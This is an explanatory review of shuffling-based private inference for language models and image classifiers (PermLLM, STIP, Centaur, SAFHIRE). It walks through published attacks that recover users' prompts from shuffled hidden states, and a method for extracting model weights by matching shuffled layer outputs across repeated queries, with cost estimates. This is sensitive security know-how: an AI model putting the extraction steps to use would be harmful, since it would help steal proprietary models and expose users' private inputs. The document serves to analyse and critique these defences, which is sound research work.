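### PermLLM shows shuffled values to the user

Researchers disagree about which systems give the client shuffled layer outputs. Li and colleagues say that several of the best-known systems do. Kim and Lee (2026), who study what shuffled outputs reveal, say that STIP and a related system called Centaur give the client only the final output, and that PermLLM shuffles the order of the tokens. The original papers on these systems mostly resolve the disagreement.

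PermLLM is a client-aided system for large language models. The provider and the user hold secret shares of every value and compute the linear layers jointly. Before a nonlinear step, they run a short protocol that converts the shares into shuffled values that only the user can read. The user applies the nonlinear step directly to these values, and the two parties then restore the order without revealing the results. A third party prepares random numbers for this in advance and takes no part in the live computation.

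*PermLLM* states in one sentence that the user draws the secret order, but its algorithms have the provider draw it. The algorithms must be right, because the shuffle would hide nothing from a user who knew the order. The third party also learns the order during preparation, so the design fails if that party shares it with the user.

Kim and Lee's description of the shuffle is incomplete. For GELU, PermLLM flattens the whole table and shuffles all its values together. For softmax and layer normalization, it shuffles the values within each row, using a different order for each row, and then shuffles the rows. In layer normalization, each row belongs to one token, so only shuffling the rows changes the order of the tokens. Softmax works on attention scores, which set how much each token draws on the others. Its table has one row for each attention head (one of several parallel attention computations),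 and each row has one value per token, so shuffling within the rows already changes the order of the tokens. When the model generates text one token at a time, layer normalization has only one row, so the shuffle only reorders the values within that row.

PermLLM is much faster than systems that keep everything hidden. On a connection of 100 megabits per second, it ran one large Transformer layer in 0.24 seconds, compared with 14.4 seconds for the cryptographic system Puma and 259.65 seconds for MPCFormer. With a faster connection, PermLLM ran a language model of 6 billion parameters at about three seconds per token, and its output was identical to the ordinary model's.

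At the last step of this design, the language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, s = Eh, where h is the last hidden state and E is a weight matrix. Zheng and colleagues note that a user who collects many score lists learns something about E. PermLLM therefore shuffles the roughly 130,000 scores. The user picks a position in the shuffled list and uses an encrypted lookup to find out which token it stands for.

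For the hidden layers, they rely on the number of possible orders and on the earlier distance-correlation results. They did not try to recover any weights. To save time, they also make the learned scales in layer normalization public, arguing that these make up less than 0.01% of the parameters and are usually close to 1. They leave open how much this helps someone steal the model, and list the "non-standard security assumption" behind shuffling as their main limitation.

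They say PP-Stream, a 2024 system that spreads private inference over several machines, also computes nonlinear steps on shuffled values. Biswas and colleagues' SAFHIRE, which combines shuffling with homomorphic encryption, is also client-aided.

### STIP and Centaur show them to the cloud

STIP addresses the different problem of running models on a rented cloud without revealing the weights or the users' data to it. Its designers needed this because they had built a campus chatbot and an assistant for car passengers but lacked the hardware to run them for many users. The system therefore has a developer who owns the weights, a cloud that runs the model, and a user.

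The developer draws the secret orders and shuffles the weights. (*Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) says that the user generates the order, but both the 2023 and the 2026 descriptions of STIP assign this to the developer.) A shuffle can be written as a matrix π, and multiplying by its transpose πᵀ undoes it. If the user sends xπ instead of x, and the developer has replaced the weights W with πᵀWπ₁, the cloud computes

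xπ · πᵀWπ₁ = xWπ₁

This is the correct result, shuffled by π₁. Each later layer's weights are arranged to match the order of the previous layer's output. The user knows only the orders of the input and the final output. The cloud sees the intermediate results, most of them shuffled, but the user does not.

STIP shuffles the values within each token's row and leaves the tokens in place. Models that generate text use a mask that keeps each token from drawing on later ones. If the tokens were shuffled too, the mask would have to be rearranged to match. The original mask is publicly known, so the cloud could work out the token order from the rearranged one.

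Each layer has its own secret orders for a similar reason. A cloud provider that knows one user's input can compare it with the shuffled version, match the columns and recover that order. If the developer used the same order for every layer, the provider could then unshuffle the whole model.

A cloud provider that signs up as a user gets the input and output orders and can run the model for itself. The 2026 version of STIP addresses this by moving the first step, the last step and two small operations into a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor. In a three-month trial with a 70-billion-parameter model, the full system was only 12% slower than the unprotected model. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* also argues that STIP's security fails for open-source models, because anyone can look up their original weights. Both services that inspired STIP used models fine-tuned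 from public ones.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CENTAUR*, found another gap in STIP, which lets the cloud see the true attention scores. Attention computes these scores by multiplying two matrices, called queries and keys. STIP shuffles both in the same order, so the shuffles cancel out in the product. An existing attack rebuilt private text almost perfectly from these scores alone. On a 100-point measure of how many words it recovered in the right sequence, it scored 100 on the language model BERT and 96.7 on GPT-2.

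Centaur closes this gap with secret sharing. The user splits the input into two shares, one for the developer and one for the cloud, and both compute on shuffled weights. At every nonlinear step, the developer sends its share to the cloud, which adds the two to recover the shuffled values. The cloud sees these values in Luo and colleagues' protocol, although Thomas and colleagues write that the developer does. At the end, the user receives shares of the output and restores its order.

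| System | What is shuffled | Who knows the order | Who sees the shuffled values | What the shuffle protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues' three servers | Layer outputs, across a whole batch | The two servers that hold shares | A helper server | The data owners' inputs |
| PermLLM | Inputs to each nonlinear step, and the final scores | The provider and the offline helper | The user | The provider's weights |
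| STIP | The weights, the user's input and most values computed from them | The developer; the user knows the first and last orders | The cloud | The weights and the user's data |
| Centaur | The weights, and values at each nonlinear step | The developer; the user knows one order | The cloud | The weights and the user's data |

Kim and Lee are right about STIP and Centaur. An attack that needs a client to see shuffled layer outputs applies to PermLLM, but it applies to those two only if the client and the cloud collude. Centaur's designers assume that they don't.

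### Recovering prompts and images from shuffled values

Several researchers have attacked shuffling to recover the user's input. Thomas and colleagues did this for language models. Their attacker has the model's weights and the shuffled hidden states from some layer, and wants the prompt. The attacker runs the model on every possible first token, sorts the resulting values and compares them with the sorted hidden states. After finding the first token, the attacker looks for the second in the same way.

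In the attacked models, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the attacker can recover the prompt one token at a time. If the vocabulary has V tokens and the prompt has N, the attacker needs at most V × N trials instead of Vᴺ. Different tokens could give sorted lists too similar to tell apart, but in practice this almost never happened.

Thomas and colleagues tested PermLLM's method, which shuffles the values within rows and then shuffles the rows, on two public language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. In each test they used 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens. They recovered 97.6% to 99.9% of the prompts exactly, depending on the model and layer.

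They conclude that PermLLM, STIP and Centaur are all insecure. This doesn't follow for PermLLM, because there the user is the one who sees the shuffled values, and the user wrote the prompt and doesn't have the weights. Zheng and colleagues had already made this point in answer to the objection that someone might search through all possible inputs.

The result is more serious for STIP and Centaur. The cloud holds a shuffled copy of the weights, so it can run guesses through the model and compare the results. It lacks the table that turns tokens into numbers, but in many language models the same table serves as the last layer, which the cloud has. Where it doesn't, Thomas and colleagues argue that the cloud could build its own list of token values by watching many requests. *Hidden No More*, the version of their work presented at ICML 2025, emphasizes models with public weights and proposes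 splitting the prompt among several machines instead of shuffling.

Luo and colleagues tested Centaur against three text-recovery attacks. On shuffled values, the average scores ranged from 0.4 to 6.4 out of 100, about what the attacks achieved on random numbers. But those attacks were designed for values in their original order, so their failure is weak evidence that shuffling would stop an attack designed to ignore the order.

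Shuffling image patches likewise stopped only an attack that expected the original order. Leggio and colleagues found that, in the early layers, even a simple linear classifier could put nearly every patch back in place. They write that shuffling alone gives "a false sense of privacy".

All of these attacks recover inputs, not weights. Thomas and colleagues' attacker uses the weights to check its guesses, and Leggio and colleagues' attacker trains its networks on images whose layer outputs it can compute. A client trying to steal a model knows the inputs but lacks the weights. It also can't work through a short list of candidates, because a weight can be any number. In both cases, though, shuffling leaves the sorted list of values unchanged.

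### Whether a secret order counts as a key

Critics may call a scheme like this security by obscurity, or relying on an attacker's ignorance of how a system works. Kerckhoffs's principle, named after the Dutch cryptographer who stated it in 1883, requires that a system stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. This matters because designs eventually leak and are much harder to replace than keys.

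By that standard, a secret order is a key, and the charge of obscurity is mistaken. The designers of these systems have published their methods and keep only the order secret. The party in charge draws the order at random and can draw another at any time. Yuan and colleagues also treat it as a key. They consider an attacker who knows both an input and its shuffled form, a standard test for ciphers, and they recommend changing the orders periodically.

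However, having a key doesn't make a cipher strong. A substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, has 26! keys, about 4 × 10²⁶. That is over a hundred million times the number of ways to order 20 values, yet people solve these ciphers by hand by counting which letters are most common, because the cipher doesn't hide letter frequencies. Shuffling similarly leaves the values themselves visible and hides only their positions.

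Modern encryption has to pass a stricter test, in which an attacker chooses two messages, receives the encryption of one of them and tries to tell which it is. The attacker must not be able to do noticeably better than chance. Shuffling fails this test because, if the two messages are (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), the attacker can recognize either one in any order. Luo and colleagues accept that a system based on shuffling "cannot directly achieve theoretical security" and defend it as a practical compromise for models too large for stronger methods.

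If a client-aided server shuffled its outputs into the same order for every request, the client could solve the linear equations as if there were no shuffle. It would get a functionally equivalent copy, with the right weights but the neurons in a different order. The server therefore has to draw a new order each time, so that the client can't match outputs from the same neuron across requests. Li and colleagues nevertheless recovered Transformer weights from shuffled outputs.

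## Recovering Transformer weights from shuffled outputs: Pythia-70m and GPT-2

Li and colleagues presented their attack in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They tested it on two small public language models, Pythia-70m (70 million parameters) and the smallest version of GPT-2 (about 124 million). The attacker is a semi-honest client that chooses the prompts and can repeat them. Each time the model generates a token, the client sees the shuffled inputs and outputs of the linear layers, along with the final probabilities. The server uses new shuffle orders for every request.

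The client works out which values in different runs came from the same neuron, without learning any of the shuffled orders. This matching is enough to set up the linear equations that shuffling is meant to prevent.

### Matching two shuffled lists

Suppose a layer with three neurons outputs (0.731, −1.208, 0.264) in one run and (0.733, −1.207, 0.263) in the next. The server shuffles the two lists differently, so the client sees:

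- First run: (0.264, 0.731, −1.208)
- Second run: (−1.207, 0.263, 0.733)

Each value in the first list has a close neighbor in the second, so the values are easy to pair up. Rearranging the second list to match the first gives (0.263, 0.733, −1.207). Both lists are now in the same order, but the client still doesn't know which neuron comes first.

For longer lists, Li and colleagues look for the pairing with the smallest total squared difference. If a and b are the two shuffled lists, and σ pairs entry i of the first with entry σ(i) of the second, they choose σ to minimize

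Σᵢ (aᵢ − b_σ(i))²

This is a standard assignment problem, and computers can solve it exactly without trying every pairing.

The method works when each value changes between runs by less than the gap between neighboring values. A different prompt might make the same three neurons output (−0.4, 0.9, 0.3). The closest pairing would then wrongly match the first neuron's 0.731 with the second neuron's 0.9. The client therefore needs nearly identical runs.

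The designers of shuffled systems relied on the enormous number of possible orders. Even after the attack, the client can't tell which order is the true one. But the number of orders only measures how hard it is to guess the right one, and matching doesn't require guessing. Similarly, a computer can sort 512 numbers with a few thousand comparisons, even though there are 512! ways to arrange them.

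Low distance correlation doesn't rule out the attack either, because it measures the relationship between the shuffled outputs and the original data, while the client compares shuffled outputs with each other.

PermLLM also shuffles the tokens' rows for layer normalization, but this doesn't protect the weights when the model generates text one token at a time. Li and colleagues point out that with other Transformers, the client can send a single token as its input.

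### Why the same prompt gives slightly different values

With an image classifier, a client could get nearly identical runs by very slightly changing a pixel's brightness. A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, and replacing one token with another usually changes the layer outputs too much for matching. The client could instead alter the values it returns after a nonlinear step, but then it would no longer be semi-honest.

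Li and colleagues found the small differences they needed in the rounding that secure systems already do. At 18 bits of precision, these systems scale every fraction up by 2¹⁸ (262,144) to store it as a whole number. The product of two such numbers is too large by a factor of 2¹⁸, so the systems divide it by 2¹⁸ and drop the remainder, a step cryptographers call truncation.

With secret sharing, neither party holds the full number, so in the simplest protocols each party truncates its own share. Suppose the number is 37 and the parties want to drop its last digit to get 3. If the shares are 12 and 25, dropping the last digit of each gives 1 + 2 = 3. If the shares are 18 and 19, the result is 1 + 1 = 2, because the dropped digits, 8 and 9, add up to 17 and the parties lose the carried 1. Since the shares are random, truncating 37 can give 3 in one run and 2 in the next.

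*GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) describes the binary version of this method. The result is normally off by at most one in the last bit. In rare cases, the two shares wrap around in different ways and the result is badly wrong. With 64-bit arithmetic and values below 2⁴⁰, the chance of this is at most about one in eight million.

Designers accept the one-bit error because it hardly affects a network's accuracy. *SecONNds* (2025), on a private-inference system for image classifiers, cites earlier work showing that networks tolerate the error well. *The Communication-Friendly Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning against Malicious Adversaries* (2024) traces the error in several protocols to the lost carry and uses the same kind of truncation in its own protocols. *Nimbus* (2024), on a private-inference system for Transformers, has the same first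 author as the attack paper and states that the carry "can be safely ignored in the inference".

That judgment was reasonable for Nimbus, which shows the client only the final answer. In a system that exposes layer outputs, the client can see the effect of the error in every layer. If the client sends the same prompt again, the random shares change, and so do some of the outputs' last digits. At 18 bits, each error is about 0.000004.

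These early differences also affect the later layers. Li and colleagues argue that they stay small because a network has a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much it can magnify a change. If the inputs S₁ and S₂ lead to the layer outputs x₁ and x₂, then

‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ L ‖S₁ − S₂‖

where the bars measure the size of a difference. This bound is only useful if L is small, and they don't report its value for either model. The better evidence is that they could match nearly all the values in their tests.

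Some secure arithmetic avoids random truncation. *On Probabilistic Truncation in Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* replaces it with a deterministic method. If every step were deterministic, repeating a prompt would give exactly the same values each time. The client could match them easily but would only get the same equation again. PermLLM's main version shares floating-point numbers, the format that graphics chips use, so it doesn't truncate this way. It still has small rounding errors, and its designers note that it could use whole numbers instead. Li and colleagues do not report testing the floating-point version.

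### From matched runs to weights

For each layer, the client picks one run as a reference and puts the values from all the other runs in the same order. It can then solve for the weights much as it would without a shuffle.

The recovered weights come out in the reference orders. Let the matrix P give the reference order of a layer's inputs and Q that of its outputs. If the true weights are W, the client recovers

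W′ = QWP⁻¹

which has the right values with its rows and columns rearranged. The client computes the nonlinear step itself, so it can keep the order Q for the next layer's inputs. The next layer's recovered weights then cancel Q, and the copy still works because of permutation symmetry.

The harder problem is solving the equations accurately. This is easiest when the inputs are very different, but matching works best when the runs are nearly identical. Here all the inputs come from one prompt and differ only through rounding, so the system has a very high condition number and can greatly amplify small errors. Li and colleagues deal with this by ignoring combinations of inputs that barely vary between runs. They tried five cutoffs, spanning four orders of magnitude, on one layer of Pythia-70m. The average error in the recovered weights stayed between 0.0153 and 0.0183, so the result didn't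 depend much on the cutoff.

In principle, the client needs to run about as many full inferences as the widest layer has inputs, which is 2,048 for Pythia-70m and 3,072 for GPT-2. Li and colleagues used 16 times as many to reduce numerical errors, which is 32,768 for Pythia-70m and 49,152 for GPT-2. (Their paper prints the second number as 49,512, apparently with two digits swapped.)

### How many values they matched

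Li and colleagues tested the attack at 14, 16 and 18 bits of precision. They cite 18 bits as the default in SecretFlow-SPU, an established framework for secure inference. They don't name the software they used to run the attacked models, so it is unclear whether they ran a complete secure protocol or only simulated its rounding.

They report matching results for two linear layers at one depth in each model. Both belong to the feed-forward part of a Transformer, which widens each token's list of values, applies GELU or a similar function, and narrows the list again. For the first of the two layers, the average numbers of correctly matched values were:

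| List of values | 14 bits | 16 bits | 18 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, 512 inputs | 508 | 511 | 512 |
| Pythia-70m, 2,048 outputs | 1,996 | 2,040 | 2,046 |
| GPT-2, 768 inputs | 756 | 766 | 766 |
| GPT-2, 3,072 outputs | 3,052 | 3,066 | 3,070 |

They write that less than 2% of the values were mismatched at every precision, but their own results show two exceptions, both for Pythia-70m at 14 bits. They mismatched 52 of 2,048 values (2.5%) in the first layer's outputs and 44 of 2,048 (2.1%) in the second layer's inputs. The discrepancy is minor, and at 18 bits they mismatched at most about 0.5% of the values in any list.

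Mismatches happen when two neurons have almost the same value, so swapping them changes the list very little. The mean squared error between the matched lists and perfectly matched ones was mostly between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶. That is small, but the equations depend on the differences between runs, which are also tiny. The square of a single 18-bit rounding error is only about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. The differences may grow as they pass through the network, but Li and colleagues don't report how large they were in the layers they tested. The accuracy of the recovered weights is therefore a better test of the matching than the mean squared error.

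### How close the recovered weights are

To check the weights, Li and colleagues put each recovered matrix back in its original order and compared every weight with the true one. They call the result an L1-norm difference, and from their description it appears to be the average error per weight. They summarize the errors as mostly between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻². Their charts print one value for each layer of the model, and these cover the following ranges:

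| Weight matrix | Pythia-70m | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention: queries, keys and values | 0.0026–0.0253 | 0.003–0.019 |
| Attention: output | 0.0003–0.0010 | 0.001–0.007 |
| Feed-forward: first layer | 0.0011–0.0026 | 0.007–0.034 |
| Feed-forward: second layer | 0.0089–0.0169 | 0.021–0.077 |

The upper end of the summary is low for GPT-2's second feed-forward layers, where every printed error is at least twice 10⁻² and the largest is nearly eight times that. Li and colleagues don't give the typical size of the weights. An average error of 0.03 would matter little if the weights were around 1, but a great deal if they were around 0.1.

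They write that the errors for Pythia-70m were consistently lower than those for GPT-2. This is true of three of the four kinds of matrix, but for the queries, keys and values, the printed errors average about 0.010 for Pythia-70m and 0.009 for GPT-2.

More inputs seem to make a layer harder to recover. The second feed-forward layer has four times as many inputs as the first, and its errors were larger in both models. Higher precision usually helped because it made the matching more accurate. But in some cases 14 bits of precision gave more accurate weights than 18, since larger rounding errors make the inputs more varied and the equations easier to solve.

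### How well the copies predict text

Li and colleagues also tested the recovered models on Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity (lower is better), which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step.

| Version of the model | Pythia-70m | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.81 | 21.11 |
| Recovered | 44.46 | 47.92 |
| Recovered, then fine-tuned | 32.43 | 21.15 |

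The recovered models work. Guessing uniformly over GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 50,000. The recovered models could predict unrelated text, even though all the equations came from repetitions of one prompt.

The copies are not functionally equivalent to the originals, however. Perplexity rose by 40% for Pythia-70m and more than doubled for GPT-2, evidently because small errors in each layer add up. The original GPT-2 was much better than the original Pythia-70m, but its copy was slightly worse than Pythia-70m's.

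Fine-tuning, which means training the copy a little further, removed nearly all of the difference in at most six minutes. Li and colleagues call this "near-lossless recovery", but they don't show how much of the improvement depended on the stolen weights, because they didn't fine-tune a model from other starting weights, such as random ones or those of a different public model. Six minutes of training from random weights would be unlikely to bring the perplexity down to 21, so the stolen weights probably helped a lot, though the weights of a related public model might have done so too.

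The paper also doesn't state which text it used for fine-tuning. If the text came from Wikitext, the same training would probably have improved the original models too, so a fair comparison would use fine-tuned originals.

Perplexity measures what Jagielski and colleagues call task accuracy, rather than fidelity. Two models can have the same perplexity and still make different predictions. Li and colleagues don't report how often the copies made the same predictions as the originals, so their measurements don't fully support the claim that a fine-tuned copy behaves almost identically.

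The tests also leave out the embedding table, a necessary part of the model that turns tokens into numbers. Li and colleagues give errors for the four kinds of matrix inside each Transformer layer but not for this table. They also don't explain where the embedding tables for the copies in the perplexity test came from.

### What an attack would cost

Li and colleagues estimate that the queries for either model would cost less than one dollar. They used OpenAI's 2025 prices per token and assumed the client would ask for very short answers, such as "yes" or "no". At a total of one dollar, each GPT-2 query would cost about 0.002 cents.

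Those are prices for ordinary inference, where the provider can read the prompt. Secure inference takes more computation and far more communication, so a provider would probably charge more. But even at a hundred times the price, the attack would cost only about $100.

The time required is also modest. Zheng and colleagues measured 0.15 seconds for one Transformer layer of GPT-2's width in PermLLM, over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. At that speed, a query through twelve layers would take 1.8 seconds, and 49,152 consecutive queries would take about a day.

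A server could notice one client sending tens of thousands of requests, but it couldn't easily tell that they all contained the same prompt, because the system hides the prompt from it.

### Attention weights in systems such as PermLLM

In the main experiments, the client sees the inputs and outputs of every linear layer. PermLLM exposes less because it keeps two multiplications secret-shared. The first multiplies queries by keys, and the second uses the attention scores to mix a third set of numbers, called values, from different tokens. The user sees the shuffled scores but never the queries, keys or values.

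A working copy doesn't need the four attention matrices separately. The query and key weights affect the scores only through their product, and the value and output weights affect the result only through theirs. Li and colleagues therefore tried to recover the two products.

They recovered the value-output product. The reported errors were at most about 0.004 for Pythia-70m, but ranged from 0.030 to 0.140 for GPT-2. They attribute the larger errors to GPT-2's 12 attention heads, which make the system of equations larger.

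They did not recover the query-key product, leaving it to future work. In each head, every attention score depends on products of one token's input values with another's, so the number of unknowns is the square of the model's width. For GPT-2 that is 589,824, compared with 768 for a single neuron in an ordinary layer. Without the query-key product, the client can't compute attention scores for a new prompt, so the published attack does not give a complete working copy of a model that PermLLM protects.

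This matters because PermLLM is the clearest example of a language-model system that shows shuffled layer outputs to its user.

### Larger models and later work

Li and colleagues acknowledge that recovered weights tend to become less accurate as models grow. Their evidence comes from only two models, which also differ in design and training, so it can't show how quickly accuracy falls as size increases. PermLLM's designers ran a model with 6 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as GPT-2. These experiments don't show whether the attack would produce a usable copy of a model that size.

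They argue that small models are enough to expose the weakness in shuffling, and they are right about the earlier security argument, which relied on the number of possible orders. That number is already astronomical for Pythia-70m's 512 values, and shuffling didn't protect them. A designer who wants to rely on shuffling in a larger model needs some other reason to think it is safe. Li and colleagues suggest adding noise or computing layer normalization privately as well.

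The closest later work is Kim and Lee's *Shuffling is Not Enough* (September 2026), which does not cite the attack on Pythia-70m and GPT-2. Kim and Lee let the client choose the input to each linear layer directly and recover the values in each column of the weight matrix, but not their order. Their main target is SAFHIRE, which uses homomorphic encryption instead of secret sharing.

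## SAFHIRE: shuffling combined with homomorphic encryption

SAFHIRE is a client-aided system for image classifiers. Biswas and colleagues published it in September 2025 and revised the paper in October 2026. They tested it on three ResNet networks with 0.27 to 21.8 million parameters, and it ran up to 7.6 times as fast as a system that keeps everything encrypted.

### One round

SAFHIRE runs one round for each linear layer:

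1. The client writes the layer's input as a long list of whole numbers, encrypts it and sends it. At the 8-bit setting, one ciphertext holds up to 1,458 numbers, so a color image of 32 × 32 pixels (3,072 numbers) needs at least three.
2. The server unpacks the list so that each number has its own ciphertext. It can't read the numbers, but it can move them, and it undoes the shuffle from the previous round.
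3. The server multiplies the numbers by its weights and adds the bias.
4. The server shuffles the results into a new secret order, packs them together again and returns them.
5. The client decrypts the results and applies ReLU. It then scales them down to the range that the next layer accepts and encrypts them for the next round.

Decryption removes the errors that accumulate during each round, so SAFHIRE never needs bootstrapping. The server still does most of the computation. In a typical convolution with 3 × 3 filters over 64 channels, it performs 576 encrypted multiplications for each output number, while the client applies ReLU once.

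The server derives each order from a secret seed, the session's identifier and the round number. Every inference is a new session, and the server rejects messages from earlier rounds, so the order changes for every layer and every inference.

Two layers are less protected than the others. The client supplies the first layer's input, so there is no earlier shuffle to undo and the client knows the order of the input. The server leaves the last layer's output unshuffled because the client has to know which score belongs to which class.

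The client may send any numbers in every round, and Kim and Lee point out that SAFHIRE doesn't require the client to prove that they are well formed. Biswas and colleagues accept this but argue that shuffling still protects the weights.

### Three cases

Biswas and colleagues compare what a client can learn from a linear layer with no shuffling, with shuffled outputs, and with both inputs and outputs shuffled. Without shuffling, the client recovers every weight and bias by sending an all-zero input and then inputs with a single 1 in each position in turn, as in GELU-Net.

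If the server shuffles only the outputs, as in SAFHIRE's first round, the client needs one more request per column. Take the layer used earlier for GELU-Net, with the rows (2, −1) and (0, 3) and the biases 1 and 4. The client sees:

- for the input (0, 0), the biases 4 and 1, in some order
- for (1, 0), the numbers 3 and 4
- for (2, 0), the numbers 4 and 5

Each neuron's output changes in equal steps, so its middle number is the average of the other two. The neuron with bias 1 must have gone from 1 to 3 to 5, because the average of 1 and 4 is 2.5, which the client didn't see. Its first weight is therefore 2. The neuron with bias 4 stayed at 4, so its first weight is 0. Repeating this for the second column gives −1 and 3. The client now knows that one neuron has weights (2, −1) and the other has (0, 3), but not which comes first.

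Biswas and colleagues conclude that the client recovers all the columns up to a common unknown order. They regard this order as the remaining protection. With 512 neurons, a number they take from ResNet-18, the chance of guessing it is 1 in 512!, or practically zero.

In the middle rounds, the server rearranges the input as well. A client that sends a 1 in the first position doesn't know which column the server will multiply by it. Biswas and colleagues argue that the client sees only "unordered mixtures" and learns only a histogram of the weights, which is how often each value occurs. In the small matrix above, −1, 0, 2 and 3 occur once each, so the histogram leaves 24 possible arrangements. Kim and Lee have since refuted this argument by recovering the sorted values of each column separately.

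| Layer | Order of the inputs | Order of the outputs | What the client can learn, according to Biswas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Known | Secret | The columns, in a common unknown order |
| Middle | Secret | Secret | A histogram of the weights |
| Last | Secret | Known | The rows, up to the unknown input order |

### Whether an unknown order protects the model

The odds of guessing the order matter only if the client needs the original order, and because of permutation symmetry, it doesn't need that order to run a copy. This symmetry applies only to neurons inside the network. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) notes that the inputs and final outputs have to stay in their original order, but SAFHIRE's client already knows both of those orders. In the first layer, the client knows which input each weight multiplies and lacks only the order of the neurons. In the last layer, it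 knows which class each row belongs to and lacks only the order of the hidden neurons that feed into that layer. A working copy doesn't need either of the orders that SAFHIRE hides in these layers.

That doesn't give the client a copy of the whole network. A recovered first layer is useful only with a second layer whose columns are in the matching order, and a histogram of the second layer doesn't provide those columns. Kim and Lee recover more than a histogram, but they don't reconstruct the matrix, even up to the order of its rows and columns. Neither paper rebuilds a working network from SAFHIRE's middle layers. Li and colleagues' attack on Pythia-70m and GPT-2 did produce working copies from reordered weights, but they didn't test SAFHIRE.

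The analysis of the first layer also has a gap, because its claim of a common order needs the neurons to have distinct biases. The client in the example can line up the two columns by matching these biases. If both biases were 4, it would find the weights 2 and 0 in the first column and −1 and 3 in the second, without knowing which belong together. Biswas and colleagues suggest resolving ties with extra requests, such as a 3 in the same position. This can settle which values go together within a column, but it doesn't link one column to another when the biases are equal.

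Equal biases are normal in convolutions, which make up most of a ResNet. Biswas and colleagues write a convolution as one large matrix, in which each position in the output image is a separate neuron and all positions in a channel share one bias. It also matters which order the client is missing. Whole channels can be reordered without changing the network's function if the next layer is adjusted to match. But *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) points out that rearranging the weights inside a filter produces a different convolution. A client that knew a filter's nine weights but not their positions would not have a working filter.

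### How shuffling can increase privacy

Biswas and colleagues also offer a second argument, based on differential privacy. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes differential privacy as a technology that quantifies the risk to individuals whose information appears in a dataset. The idea is that a published result should be almost as likely whether or not any one person's data was different. Formally, a randomized procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

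Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every set S of possible results and every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's entry. A small ε means that the two probabilities are nearly equal. The δ allows for rare failures. If δ is 1, every procedure meets the condition, so it guarantees nothing.

Suppose a survey asks 10,000 people whether they have ever evaded taxes. Each person secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads or "no" for tails. Each answer is therefore true with probability 3/4. Seeing someone's "yes" changes the odds that they evaded taxes by at most a factor of 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. This is called local differential privacy because each person adds the randomness before anyone else sees the answer.

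In the shuffle model, a trusted party then removes the names and mixes up the answers, so an observer can only count them. About 5,000 people answered by the second coin, and the number of "yes" answers among them typically differs from its average by about 35. One person's answer changes the total by at most 1, which is hard to detect against that variation. Feldman, McMillan and Talwar's *Hiding Among the Clones* (2020) describes the other people's random answers as "clones" of the two answers the person might have given.

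Shuffling alone cannot provide this privacy. If everyone answered truthfully and the observer already knew 9,999 of the answers, the total would reveal the last one. The standard analysis, reviewed in *Decomposition-Based Optimal Bounds for Privacy Amplification via Shuffling* (2025), therefore assumes that the answers are randomized before they are shuffled. Feldman and colleagues give numerical evidence that shuffling adds no privacy when the local guarantee is too weak for the number of people.

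### SAFHIRE's conditional theorem

In SAFHIRE, the values in a layer output take the place of the survey answers. The random errors from encryption, mostly from packing the values together, are meant to randomize each value, and putting the values in a secret order shuffles them. Biswas and colleagues apply Feldman and colleagues' result here.

Let n be the number of values in the layer output, and suppose each value is already (ε₀, δ₀)-locally private. Write g for e^ε₀, the factor by which one value can change an observer's odds. The theorem then gives the whole shuffled output a guarantee of

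ε ≤ ln(1 + (g − 1)/(g + 1) · (8√(g · ln(4/δ))/√n + 8g/n))

provided that g is at most n/(16 ln(2/δ)). For the survey, g is 3 and n is 10,000. With δ set to one in a million, ε falls from 1.1 to about 0.24, so the factor of 3 becomes about 1.27.

The theorem's full failure allowance also includes local failures. It is δ plus a term proportional to nδ₀, which is about 26,500 × δ₀ with the survey's numbers. If the local guarantee failed once in 10,000 times, that term would be about 2.65, and an allowance above 1 makes the overall guarantee meaningless.

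The proof takes only a few lines because Feldman and colleagues had already done the mathematics. The open question is whether SAFHIRE's values are locally private. Biswas and colleagues plotted the errors in the first layer of ResNet-20 and found that they followed a bell curve. Bell-curve noise is a standard way to achieve differential privacy, but it has to be large enough relative to the difference it is meant to hide.

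SAFHIRE's errors are too small for that by design. At 8 bits, the permitted values are 1/256 apart, and decryption is correct only if the error is below 1/512. Suppose one set of weights gives an output of 3/256 and another gives 4/256. The client receives a slightly wrong number in each case, but rounding it gives exactly 3/256 or 4/256, so the errors hide nothing about which set the server used. Biswas and colleagues found no differences between SAFHIRE's outputs and those of the same rounded network without encryption. This is good for accuracy but leaves no noise for shuffling to amplify. Kim and Lee have proved that if two inputs give outputs at least one step apart, errors within this limit can't meet the theorem's condition.

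Even if the condition held, turning it into protection for the weights would take more work. Changing one person's data in a survey changes one answer, whereas changing one weight in a convolution affects nearly every position in a channel, or roughly a thousand values in ResNet-20's first layer. The client can also make many requests. Under the simplest rule for combining guarantees, the ε values add up, so 100 requests with an ε of 0.24 each give a total of 24, which allows the odds to change by a factor of more than 20 billion.

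### What the revised paper concedes

The original paper had presented the privacy argument with more confidence. Biswas and colleagues wrote that their observations "empirically verify" local privacy, so the theorem applies to SAFHIRE. They said that the first layer's errors were representative of every convolutional layer and that the guarantee did not interfere with correct decryption. Servers could add extra noise to strengthen the guarantee.

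The October 2026 version, which was reviewed at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, adds a discussion of when the theorem applies. It says that the plotted errors support the condition "empirically rather than analytically" and don't limit how large the rare errors could be. It also says that later layers should behave similarly, but doesn't prove this. It acknowledges that a guarantee for the weights would have to account for every value that a weight affects, across all rounds and repeated requests. A rigorous description of the packing errors remains an open problem.

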